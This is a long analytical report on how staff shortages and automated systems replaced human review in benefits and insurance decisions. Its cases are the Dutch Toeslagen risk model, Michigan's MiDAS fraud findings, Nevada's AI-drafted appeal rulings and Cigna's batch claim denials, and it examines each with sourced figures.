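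The tax service dealt with a shortage of staff in two different ways. Toeslagen flagged claims with a risk model and based the number of flags it sent for review on how many officials were available. For twelve days in 2016, the service's debt collection centre stopped assessing people with larger debts and treated them all as culpable.

### How staffing set the number of flags

Toeslagen began using its risk classification model in April 2013 to choose which rent and childcare claims an official should handle before payment. The finance ministry's fullest account of the model is a November 2021 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, Toeslagen's computer system drafted decisions on new and changed claims. The model used the data behind these drafts, such as income, household and rent, to score each claim from 0 to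 1, with 1 as the highest risk of an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2.

Staff had trained the model on claims that officials had already found correct or incorrect, and it gave more weight to features that separated the two groups well. One such feature was a rent divisible by ten, presumably because people who copy the figure from their contract usually enter an amount exact to the cent. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022, 42 per cent of the selected rent claims had this feature, compared with 6 per cent of all rent claims.

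Officials received the claims with the highest scores. Selected claimants had to wait for an official's decision, sometimes for several months, before they got a new benefit or an increase. To keep the wait short, Toeslagen selected only as many claims as its staff could handle, so when few officials were free, they received only the claims with the very highest scores. In a second letter two weeks later, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the Ministerie van Financiën explained that Toeslagen left out claims, even high-scoring ones, if nothing had changed, if it had recently checked them or if an objection was in progress.

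The ministry later hired the consultancy PwC to trace who had used the scores. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) shows that the number of selections followed staffing. It rose until 2017, then fell in 2018 and 2019 because Toeslagen had less capacity for high-risk investigations. In November 2019 Toeslagen stopped selecting claims with the model and moved the officials to its growing backlogs of objections and complaints. Managers formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law.

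Unlike the institutions Naito wrote about, Toeslagen controlled its own caseload. When it lost reviewers, it could cut the number of flags, so the time per case did not have to fall.

But matching the number of flags to the available staff protects review time only if managers estimate realistically how long a case takes. If they wrongly assume an official can properly decide twenty claims a day, they will send twenty, and officials will rush every review even though no backlog forms. The ministry's letters do not give the figure Toeslagen used.

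This way of rationing checks also concentrated them on people with lower incomes and people without partners. Childcare claimants selected for checks had an average income of €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and 23 per cent had a partner, compared with 86 per cent. For years the model also treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. The Ministerie van Financiën concluded in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that Toeslagen should not have used the model in this form.

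### What the reviewers saw and did

The selected claims went to teams for intensive supervision of individual claimants, known as IST teams. Officials on these teams saw neither the score nor the reason for it. The ministry told parliament that the officials did not know why a claim had reached them, but PwC, which interviewed 56 employees, found that they knew it had scored high. Several employees told PwC that officials may have searched the evidence extra carefully for a problem that would confirm the score.

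Officials also need more time to review a claim when they don't know why the model flagged it. If they know the flag came from a round rent figure, they can check the contract first. Otherwise they have to go through the whole claim. Toeslagen changed this in a successor model, which it tested on 500 rent claims in 2021. Officials in that trial knew why the system had selected a claim and told the claimant the reason.

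An IST official first judged whether each selected claim looked risky, and approved it without further investigation if it did not. PwC counted investigations in 76,222 of the 92,882 claims selected from 2014 to 2019, or 82 per cent. The true share may be somewhat higher, because PwC could not count investigations that involved neither a letter nor a correction.

Officials usually investigated by writing to the claimant for evidence, which they then compared with the legal conditions. For childcare benefit, these included the parents' working hours and their own contribution to the costs. Until October 2019, officials applied the conditions strictly. If a parent had left a small part of that contribution unpaid, an official could reject the whole claim, stop the benefit and reclaim what Toeslagen had already paid. As with Robodebt's averaging, more time per file would not have made the rule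 less harsh, because officials would still have found the missing payment.

### Outcomes of the selected claims

In January 2024 Toeslagen published *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an analysis of what happened to claims that its risk classification model had selected for manual handling. The claims involved about 80,000 people, some of whom were selected more than once.

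| Outcome after manual handling | Rent benefit | Childcare benefit | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 26,069 | 10,181 | 36,250 | 39% |
| Lowered | 19,186 | 6,155 | 25,341 | 27% |
| Unchanged | 17,380 | 7,866 | 25,246 | 27% |
| Raised | 4,115 | 1,813 | 5,928 | 6% |
| All selected claims | 66,828 | 26,054 | 92,882 | |

The four outcomes add up to slightly less than the total. Across all selected childcare claims, including those officials left alone, the average benefit fell by €4,488, from €9,971. For rent claims, it fell by €896, from €2,099.

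Officials left the benefit unchanged or raised it in about a third of cases, so they were not confirming every flag. But many people lost their benefit without an official finding anything wrong with the claim. PwC was therefore too generous when it took the 61,591 stopped and lowered benefits to mean that Toeslagen had spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment. Some of them had certainly claimed too much. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023) gives the example of a tenant whose home does not qualify for rent benefit.

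These claimants lost their benefit because they did not answer a letter. Toeslagen asked for evidence in 66,239 cases and received none in 28,212 of them. If a claimant did not reply in full, the law required Toeslagen to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline before stopping the benefit. Yet in 24,828 of the 36,250 stopped cases, or 68 per cent, officials had sent a first letter and no reminder. Some of these claimants may have answered the first letter in full, but a later study of individual files suggests that this was rare. In its sample of 100 stopped childcare claims, 88 claimants had replied incompletely or not at all, and officials had reminded only six of them.

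A claimant who stayed silent, or whose documents Toeslagen lost, therefore lost the benefit by default. Stopping the benefit was also quicker for the official, who would otherwise have had to keep the file open until the reminder expired. Lack of time may explain some of the missing reminders, but not all of them. In several work processes, Toeslagen used a standard letter that reminded the claimant and stopped the benefit at the same time, so an official with more time would have sent the same letter.

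The study of files, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, appeared in December 2024. Officials who had never handled the model's selections went through 2,400 files, half from the model and half from other checks, and recorded each step their colleagues had taken. The study found no sign that the colleagues had treated the model's selections more harshly. They had phoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the 1,200 model cases and in 83 of the 1,200 others. Of the model files, 1,143 contained a written report of the handling, which makes it unlikely that officials had decided these claims in bulk.

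This comparison cannot show that the reviews were careful. The other checks took place in the same office in the same years, so any shortage of time could have affected both groups equally. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable, because officials had often checked those claimants shortly before and did not need to ask for much. The officials who read the files recorded what had happened but did not judge whether the decision was right.

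Objections give a rough indication of accuracy. In the 1,200 model cases, 102 claimants objected or asked for a revision, and 65 of them succeeded. This success rate of almost two-thirds can't be applied to all decisions, because people with a strong case are more likely to object and the researchers had picked equal numbers of files from groups with different outcomes.

Wrong decisions could also have affected later selections, because Toeslagen used officials' decisions to train the model further. If an official stopped a parent's benefit because she had not answered a letter, and Toeslagen then entered her claim as an example of an incorrect one, the model would learn to flag people similar to parents who do not answer letters. Toeslagen also trained the model on some randomly selected claims, which would have weakened this effect.

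### Twelve days in February 2016

The clearest Dutch case of workload replacing review happened at the tax service's national collection centre and did not involve the risk model. People who could not repay a benefit debt at once could get a standard payment plan that spread the whole debt over 24 months. If they could not afford that, they could ask for a personal plan with instalments they could afford. Before agreeing, officials might assess whether the debt resulted from intent or gross negligence. If they thought it did, they labelled the person accordingly and refused the personal plan.

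From 10 to 22 February 2016, the centre gave people the label without assessing them if their debts exceeded €3,000 a year for childcare benefit or a total of €5,000 for other benefits. Its managers knew about the practice. According to Belastingdienst's *Onderzoeksrapport ADR* (2021), a letter to parliament from the two responsible state secretaries, the only purpose was to keep the workload manageable.

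The letter accompanied a report by the government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk. In November 2020 the ministry had told parliament about an allegation that, to clear backlogs, the centre had labelled everyone with a childcare debt above €3,000. The auditors confirmed this from the tax service's documents and interviews with officials. In those twelve days, 990 people received the label, and for 920 of them nobody had assessed the substance of the case. The state secretaries wrote that this should never have happened. Ministers have little reason to exaggerate this admission, so it is stronger evidence than there is for the disputed quotas in Australia.

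This was batch approval in the sense used earlier, since a single instruction decided 920 cases. The trigger was the amount owed, which was weak evidence of intent. Under the strict rules of the time, a parent who had missed a small payment to the childcare provider could owe a whole year's benefit, a debt well above €3,000.

The label could ruin a family financially. Suppose a single mother has to repay €9,600 in childcare benefit for one year. Under the standard plan, she has to pay €400 a month for two years. If she earns the average income of the childcare claimants the model selected, that is almost a third of her income. Under a personal plan, she might have paid €50 a month. The ministry acknowledged in December 2021 that people with the label could fall below the subsistence minimum and face forced collection. In some cases, the tax service also refused to join a voluntary settlement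 of all their debts.

The centre saved surprisingly little work this way. If an assessment takes half an hour, 920 of them take 460 hours. The period had nine working days, so about ten officials with five productive hours a day could have done them all. The centre may have had a much larger stock of older requests, though, and may not have had ten officials who knew how to make the assessment. The auditors found that the centre relied heavily on new employees and agency workers who knew little about debt collection, and the state secretaries conceded that the written instructions had been poor.

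The centre had another way to reduce the work, which it adopted on 23 February 2016. From then until August 2017, officials assessed intent or gross negligence only if someone owed more than €10,000 for one type of benefit in one year. Below that limit, people could have a personal plan. A parent with a childcare debt of €4,000 would have received the label without an assessment the day before the change, and would have qualified for a personal plan without one the day after. Both rules saved officials' time, but the old rule made the family bear the risk of error, while the new one left it with the state.

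The tax service also used an amount of money in place of an assessment outside the twelve days. The auditors found that between 2012 and 2019 it had automatically rejected requests for voluntary debt settlement because the debt was above a limit. They found no record of how managers had chosen such limits or whether anyone had checked that they were lawful. Since March 2021, officials have checked every rejection by hand.

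These limits may also explain a difference among the people whom the risk model selected. After their cases closed, 12 per cent of the selected childcare claims resulted in the label, compared with about 1 per cent of the rent claims. According to the December 2024 study, this may be because, in some periods, a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. Childcare debts are usually larger, so more of them would have exceeded that amount.

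### Staffing, targets and time per file

In 2023 a parliamentary committee of inquiry into fraud policy questioned officials under oath, including Mr Veringmeier, who ran Toeslagen's enforcement policy and data analysis for most of the period from 2011 to 2018 (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). He said that Toeslagen had about 600 permanent and 600 flexible workers, of whom only twenty investigated fraud. When his own team, also of about twenty, wanted a check done, the request first went to a production-control team, which looked at the available capacity. His testimony supports the ministry's account that staffing limited the number of checks.

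Asked whether he had enough staff, Veringmeier said his team had probably been large enough for its own work, which he distinguished from that of the officials who carried out the checks. He also said the office he joined in 2011 had spent its first years trying to survive and had put making payments ahead of supervision. People made an enormous number of errors because they could not follow the rules, he said, and the office took those errors for abuse.

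The evidence that the tax service's 2016 severance scheme caused the later loss of reviewers is weak, although the scheme is an obvious possible cause. PwC does not explain why capacity for high-risk investigations fell in 2018 and 2019. The number of selected claims was still rising in 2017, so if departures under the scheme shrank the IST teams, the effect was slow to appear. The only documented cause is the November 2019 decision to move officials to objections and complaints.

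In its letters about the model, the ministry mentions no savings target or daily quota for IST officials. It does say that Toeslagen regularly evaluated the model's yield but gave too little thought to its purpose and overall results. This falls well short of showing that officials had individual targets, though a ministry explaining itself to parliament is unlikely to provide such evidence.

According to the December 2024 study, the committee's final report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators, that nobody had corrected it for bias, and that its use violated the rights to equal treatment and privacy. The committee also criticised the office for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. These faults concern which people Toeslagen selected and how it regarded them, so longer reviews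 would not have removed them.

The time staff spent working on each case, in minutes or seconds, does not appear in the ministry's letters on the model, PwC's figures on the selected claims, Toeslagen's data analysis or the study of 2,400 files. The data analysis gives some intervals in days, such as an average of 530 days between the handling of a childcare claim and the final award, but these include long periods when nobody was working on the file.

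The ministry's letters do not give the size of the IST teams that reviewed the selected claims, and without it nobody can say whether the reviews were hurried. Toeslagen selected about 1,300 claims a month. If twenty officials reviewed them, each with 100 productive hours a month, they had about an hour and a half per claim. Sixty officials would have had just over four and a half hours. The real figure would be lower in either case, because the teams also did other checks.

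The records do indicate that capacity determined how many claims officials reviewed, that officials usually handled those claims one by one, and that the collection centre dropped individual assessment for twelve days to keep its workload down. The missing times may never have been recorded. A Mr Koemans, a manager at the consultancy Deloitte who helped develop the model from June 2013, told the committee in another hearing that the team had produced very few progress reports (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). He had learned how the model worked by reading its code. Similarly, the internal auditors could not answer some of their questions at the collection centre because the information no longer existed or nobody could trace it.

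## US unemployment agencies: state audits and court records

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance under the supervision of the US Department of Labor, and the federal government funds much of the administration. Michigan is the best-documented US case of an agency removing human review. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse people of fraud, penalise them and start collecting the money. The agency later re-examined more than 62,000 of these findings and put staff back into the process. In 2020, a surge in claims during the pandemic tested that remedy.

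### How MiDAS found fraud

The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps of "auto-adjudication" in an opinion on a lawsuit by five claimants. MiDAS generated a flag, then a questionnaire, then a finding based on logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules. It could also collect money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

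Many flags came from averaging, as in Robodebt, but MiDAS averaged wages over a quarter. If a warehouse worker earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost his job, and truthfully reported no income for the other seven weeks of the quarter, MiDAS would have assigned him $600 for each of the thirteen weeks and flagged him for hiding $4,200.

The claimant then had ten days to answer multiple-choice questions, including whether he had intentionally given false information. Some answers automatically triggered a fraud finding. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the questions went to a mailbox on the benefits website, which people might have had no reason to check. The agency began collecting after a 30-day appeal period. Penalties could reach 400 per cent, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2017).

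### Budget cuts, layoffs and automation

MiDAS is often described as a replacement for laid-off agency staff. Bridge Michigan reports that the layoffs came a year before the software and concludes that the algorithms essentially replaced people. Undark reports that the two happened at the same time and describes the laid-off workers as former fraud investigators.

Reports from 2012 support the earlier date. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, reported that the agency would lay off 177 temporary workers on 31 August and 255 permanent workers on 1 October, leaving about 800 employees. According to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012), the agency made the cuts because federal money for administration falls when unemployment falls, and Michigan's caseload had halved since 2009. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400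 unemployment workers* (2012) reported that about half the states were adjusting their staff because of reduced federal funding.

Michigan began the MiDAS software project before the layoffs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that the state solicited bids and hired a project manager while Stephen Geskey ran the agency, between 2008 and 2011. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that Michigan cut $3 billion of spending from 2009 to 2011 and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Carr also reports that state auditors had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

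A shortage of money led to both the layoffs and the software, but none of these sources shows that one caused the other. One plausible guess is that managers who knew new software was coming found it easier to let staff go. Another is that they were less willing to build a human check into MiDAS once a third of the staff had left.

By the director's account, the layoffs did weaken fraud work in another way. DeSantis (2013), in *Employers*, reports that the agency told staff in a memo not to attend fraud hearings unless at least $15,000 was at stake. The director, Steve Arwood, told a state Senate committee that the layoffs had forced him to adopt the policy temporarily, and the agency withdrew the memo within days. The policy had become public when a judge ordered a former hospital employee to repay almost $3,000 but threw out penalties of up to $12,000 because nobody from the agency had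 come to defend its fraud finding.

In that case, the staff shortage helped the person accused. Under MiDAS, the default went against the claimant, because the agency needed no staff to make a finding and the finding stood unless the claimant appealed in time. Claimants who wanted to query a letter also could not rely on reaching the agency by phone. Even in August 2012, before most of the layoffs took effect, it answered fewer than a tenth of more than a million calls.

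Staff were still short of time after the launch. In a September 2014 report cited by Government Technology, CSG, the project manager, put tasks from old cases at 33 per cent of the agency's workload and expected the backlog to continue. MiDAS was meanwhile deciding cases from as far back as 2007.

### The state's re-examination

In 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the findings reviewed by then were wrong. In 2017 the agency reviewed findings in which staff had also played a part. The final totals, published that August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), exclude 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed.

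| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The division between the two groups may not be reliable. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. In August it counted over 5,000 fewer, and it did not explain the difference in its announcements.

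A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The percentages therefore measure how often fraud accusations were reversed, not how often the underlying debt was false. The difference still mattered greatly to claimants, because the penalty depended on the fraud accusation.

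The agency re-examined only the findings that investigators had confirmed, and it did not publish how many flags they had dismissed. Without that number, readers cannot judge what the investigators contributed, so the table does not establish that a human check halved the error rate.

The table is consistent with investigators having caught most of the wrong flags or none of them. If 85 of every 100 flags were wrong in both groups, and investigators never dismissed a correct one, they must have confirmed only about 12 of the 85 wrong flags, along with the 15 correct ones, for 44 per cent of their confirmed findings to be wrong. They would have caught 86 per cent of the errors, and the 22,589 findings would be what was left of about 84,000 flags. But if the flags sent to investigators were stronger to begin with, and only 44 in 100 were wrong, investigators could have confirmed every flag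 without reading the file.

There is some reason to think the groups differed from the start. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases that later involved both agency staff and contact with the claimant. Someone who answers a letter may have a better defence than someone who does not, or may admit the mistake. The contact may also have improved decisions by itself, however little time the investigator spent on the file.

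Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 fraud cases with staff involvement. The agency had reversed its accusation in 6,872 of them, almost half.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over the whole quarter | 72% |
| Agency reached the claimant and obtained new information | 15% |
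| Information had arrived after the decision and was on file | 7.5% |
| Claimant had received no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Most of the reversals thus came from the averaging method, which the Department of Labor later disallowed. As with Robodebt, more time would have helped the warehouse worker only if the investigator had used it to ask the worker's employer for weekly wages, and the agency admitted that employers often do not comply. In the review, the agency reversed findings based on averaging unless an employer supplied the weekly figures.

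Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for the cases where the agency later reached the claimant or read information that had come in late. These cases make up 22.5 per cent of the reversals, or about 11 per cent of all the staff-involved findings reviewed by then. Leaving aside the averaging cases, this is a rough upper limit on the share that lack of time could explain, because some of the claimants reached later may have been impossible to reach at the time.

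The pace of the re-examination also suggests that the agency could have had a person check every fraud finding. It reviewed those 14,454 cases between early January and early May 2017, or more than 800 a week. In the MiDAS period, it had made about 700 fraud findings a week, counting those that went to appeal. The comparison is inexact because the agency may have borrowed staff from other work in 2017, and a full check would also have had to cover flags that did not end in a finding.

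### How staff came back into the process

Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, had automated findings switched off around August 2015. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, she did so because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Geskey, who by then worked on policy, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell whether he had advised Moffet-Massey or her predecessor.

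A month after the switch-off, a Department of Labor official warned her by email that every fraud finding required a complete investigation, including a chance for the claimant to respond, and that an automated system could not make such a finding. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours on the federal manuals and found no such limit. In November 2015 the department formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

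In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to stop collecting money from people accused of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, the World Socialist Web Site reported. The agency settled a federal suit the following month and said that the agreement reflected many changes it had made since 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Michigan also began requiring by law that a person review every fraud accusation, a reform that Bridge Michigan attributes to the scandal. In a separate class action, the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024.

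One of the claimants' lawyers doubted that the new reviewers changed much, telling Metro Times that the agency still followed many of the same abusive standards, only now through individuals. He had an interest in the case, but the 44 per cent reversal rate gives his argument some support, because individuals had already taken part in the findings it covers.

### The remedy under load

At the peak in spring 2020, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency received 77 times as many weekly claims as in an average week before the pandemic. According to the agency's reply to a 2023 state audit, *Fraud and Investigation Activities*, managers moved the entire Investigations Division to other work, such as processing claims, on 28 March 2020. The agency then had no investigations division for 55 days. A few investigators returned on 22 May, and consultants from Deloitte joined them in July. The division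 returned to full strength only in January 2021, when it also had 30 extra temporary staff.

The agency itself says it moved investigators partly to help process claims, which is direct evidence that a surge in claims can remove human review. The effect on fraud is harder to isolate because, from 5 April to 19 May, a programming error also let people file a claim and receive a first payment on the same day, before the fraud software had checked it. An outside report estimated that between March and October 2020 the agency paid $2.7 to $2.8 billion on claims that probably came from impostors, nearly all of it in the first 90 days of the pandemic. Investigators might have noticed the error sooner if they had stayed in their usual jobs, but they could not have examined claims one by one at that speed.

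Michigan's Auditor General reported on the state unemployment agency's fraud work in December 2023. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, the audit found that the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and 8 December 2022 and closed 99.9 per cent of them after a manual review. It also recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7 per cent of them, partly through rules built into MiDAS.

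A closure rate of 99.9 per cent could reflect either hard work or cursory review. The agency's reply gives the number of temporary staff it added but not the size of the division, and neither the reply nor the news account gives the time spent per case. If careful review took half an hour per referral, 300,000 referrals would take 150,000 hours. An investigator with 100 productive hours a month would have had 2,300 hours between the division's return in January 2021 and the December 2022 cut-off, so about 65 investigators could have reviewed them all if they did nothing else.

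The 1.5 million closed investigations would have needed another 330 people at the same pace, and the whole agency had about 800 employees after the 2012 layoffs. Officials therefore very probably did not spend half an hour on each investigation. Part of the gap is explained by the MiDAS rules, which closed some cases without any official looking at them. Human review was again absent in those cases, but this time the agency usually dropped the matter or left the claim unpaid.

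Michigan Capitol Confidential also reports that nearly 80 per cent of about 800,000 open investigations concerned claims on which the agency had made no payments. That count is larger than the roughly 570,000 open cases implied by the other figures, so it probably covers a wider group of cases. An unpaid claim may be a fraud that the agency stopped or an honest claim still awaiting payment, and the percentage does not separate the two.

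The auditors also sampled fraudulent claims. Investigators had not tried to identify the filer in 70 per cent of them, had not tried to recover the money or impose penalties in 96.7 per cent, and had not referred 90 per cent to law enforcement. Another unit of the agency sometimes closed issues without the required investigation, according to Michigan News Source, which quotes the audit.

These errors are missed fraud, the opposite of the false accusations of 2013 to 2015. The theory of hurried review predicts them here because closing a case is much quicker than pursuing an impostor. But the agency gave another explanation. It said that many trails ended at international criminal groups, and that federal investigators were accepting only referrals above $250,000 or with special circumstances. Even an investigator with unlimited time would have dropped some of these cases. The agency also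 objected that the auditors had deliberately picked some claims from cases already linked to organised crime. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of about 30, which is too small to support firm conclusions about 300,000 referrals.

Workload did not return to its old level after the pandemic. In one large category of cases, mainly people suspected of working while on benefits, the agency opened 7,782 investigations in 2019 and 30,938 in 2023, before the year had ended. Unless its tools had improved, it would have needed about four times as many investigators to spend the same time on each case. By October 2023 it had nearly 50 temporary staff helping with these and with old identity-theft cases, and funding to keep them through at least June 2024. Fraud penalties in this category rose from $372,250 to almost $12.5 million over the same years. The agency attributed the rise to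 better data matching, which may be right, but nobody has re-examined these findings as the state did the earlier ones, so the rise does not show that the accusations were sound.

### Federal deadlines as processing targets

The Department of Labor, which told Michigan that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation, also sets standards for speed. Under its regulations, a state should decide at least 60 per cent of first-level appeals within 30 days and 80 per cent within 45 days, with similar standards for first payments. Such deadlines make sense because people without wages cannot wait long for a decision.

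Timeliness standards for unemployment appeals work as a caseload quota because the number of incoming appeals determines how many decisions the state must issue each month. The standards limit calendar days, not the time spent working on each appeal, so a state can meet them by hiring more referees (the officials who hear appeals) or by giving each appeal less time.

The pressure is greatest on an office with a backlog. Suppose an office can decide 100 appeals a week and must issue 60 per cent of its decisions within 30 days. If all the appeals are recent, it meets this standard easily. If half are from last year, only 50 per cent of its decisions are on time and it fails, although it has done just as much work. To decide the 50 old appeals and still reach 60 per cent, it would have to issue 125 decisions a week, with a fifth less time for each. Alternatively, it could leave the old appeals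 undecided.

### Nevada's drafted rulings

During the pandemic, Nevada's weekly unemployment claims rose from 20,000 to 200,000, and more than 40,000 appeals piled up, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). In August 2024, state officials approved a contract for Google to provide a generative AI tool to the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation.

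The referee still holds the hearing by video. The tool then compares the transcript and documents with state and federal law and drafts a ruling, which the referee checks and signs. The draft raises the same problem as an algorithmic flag because signing it is the quickest way to close the case.

Officials have given quite different figures for the time involved.

| Date of the claim | AI draft | Referee's check | Same work without the tool |
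|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 minutes | not stated | 3 hours on average |
| May 2025 | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | 15 minutes to a day |
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes to several hours |

The 2024 figures come from an early report by The Nevada Independent, and the 2026 figures from its later article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. None of them is a recorded review time, and the 2024 figures are doubtful because accounts of the tool's status conflict. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the tool as already in use and linked it to the near-elimination of the backlog. In its awards entry *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation likewise claimed "early results" of up to 75 per cent faster decisions. Yet in March 2026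 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to introduce it within weeks. If the tool had not been used before then, referees had cleared most of the backlog without it.

The awards entry also lists federal timeliness benchmarks among its successes, and attributes them to the Department of Justice instead of the Department of Labor. It describes consistency as "significantly improved" but gives no figures for the improvement or for how often referees change a draft.

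Whether three to five minutes could be enough depends on what the referee already knows. Stanfield argued that referees had sat through the hearing and knew what to look for. Officials in Michigan and Australia often lacked this advantage because they first saw the case when they opened the file. But Stanfield also said that a hearing can last five hours. The transcript would then be perhaps 45,000 words long, and a referee could reread about a thirtieth of it in five minutes.

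In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but the draft doesn't show when a document has been missed. To notice that, the referee has to remember the document or go back through the record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says both faults have been fixed.

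With the longer check, the savings depend on the type of appeal. A ruling that used to take three hours would take 15 to 35 minutes in all, while one that used to take ten minutes would take longer than before. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes the objection that the state will save time only if the review is "very cursory". The department's own figures support this objection for simple appeals, but half an hour of checking could still save a lot of time on complex ones.

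The department had introduced the tool by the time The Nevada Independent published a later opinion piece, *Wrong answers, faster*. In it, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll expects that a referee who often rejects drafts will come to be seen as a bottleneck. He offers no evidence from Nevada, and the tool was too new for there to be much. His prediction can be tested using the contract, which requires the tool to produce drafts that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. If the tool only just meets that standard, careful referees should change about one draft in ten. If they change far fewer, the department will need to find out whether the drafts have improved or the referees have stopped checking.

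## Systems with recorded review times or daily quotas

Nevada's review times are officials' estimates. The best-known figure from an organisation's own records comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna is a private company, and its patients had already received the treatment in question, but its records give a working time per case, which the Dutch and Michigan records lack.

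### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's process for cheap, common tests, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), uses a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each. When a clinic bills for a vitamin D test, for example, software checks whether the list pairs that test with the diagnosis code on the bill. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide claims. Former employees said these directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

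ProPublica attributes the 1.2 seconds to company documents but doesn't explain the calculation. A later article, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), describes spreadsheets from January and February 2022 on which Cigna counted each director's cases and gave every type of task a "handle time". Cigna said a handle time was the average time its directors took to reach a decision. The 1.2 seconds may be the handle time for a PxDx denial. If so, it was Cigna's general average for that task, and nobody had timed each of those 300,000 denials.

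The case counts provide a check on review times that does not depend on the average. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, or 328 hours at eight hours a day, which would have given her just under ten seconds per claim if she had done nothing else. At 1.2 seconds each, the claims would have taken her about 40 hours.

Cigna did not answer detailed questions about these counts, which former directors said were total denials. It later said the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, but would not say how. Even if the true count were only a sixth of 121,000, the director would have had no more than a minute per claim.

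A doctor can hardly open a file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure suggests batch approval rather than hurried review. If a doctor approved a batch of fifty with one click and spent a minute doing it, the average would be 1.2 seconds per claim. The average alone doesn't rule out a few proper reviews, since two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the other 99 would also come to 1.2 seconds. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

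Cigna turned to batch approval of denials to save money, not to clear a backlog. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the batch list. Its officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the denials would save money only if staff spent hardly any time on them.

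Cigna's spreadsheets allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, which is a request to approve treatment in advance. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours. A director with five productive hours a day would have had 205 hours in those two months. Cigna would therefore have needed almost 100 directors working on nothing else, but it shared the spreadsheet with just over 70. Muney said that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more. The company's own decision had created the caseload, as happens when a benefits agency connects a new data source.

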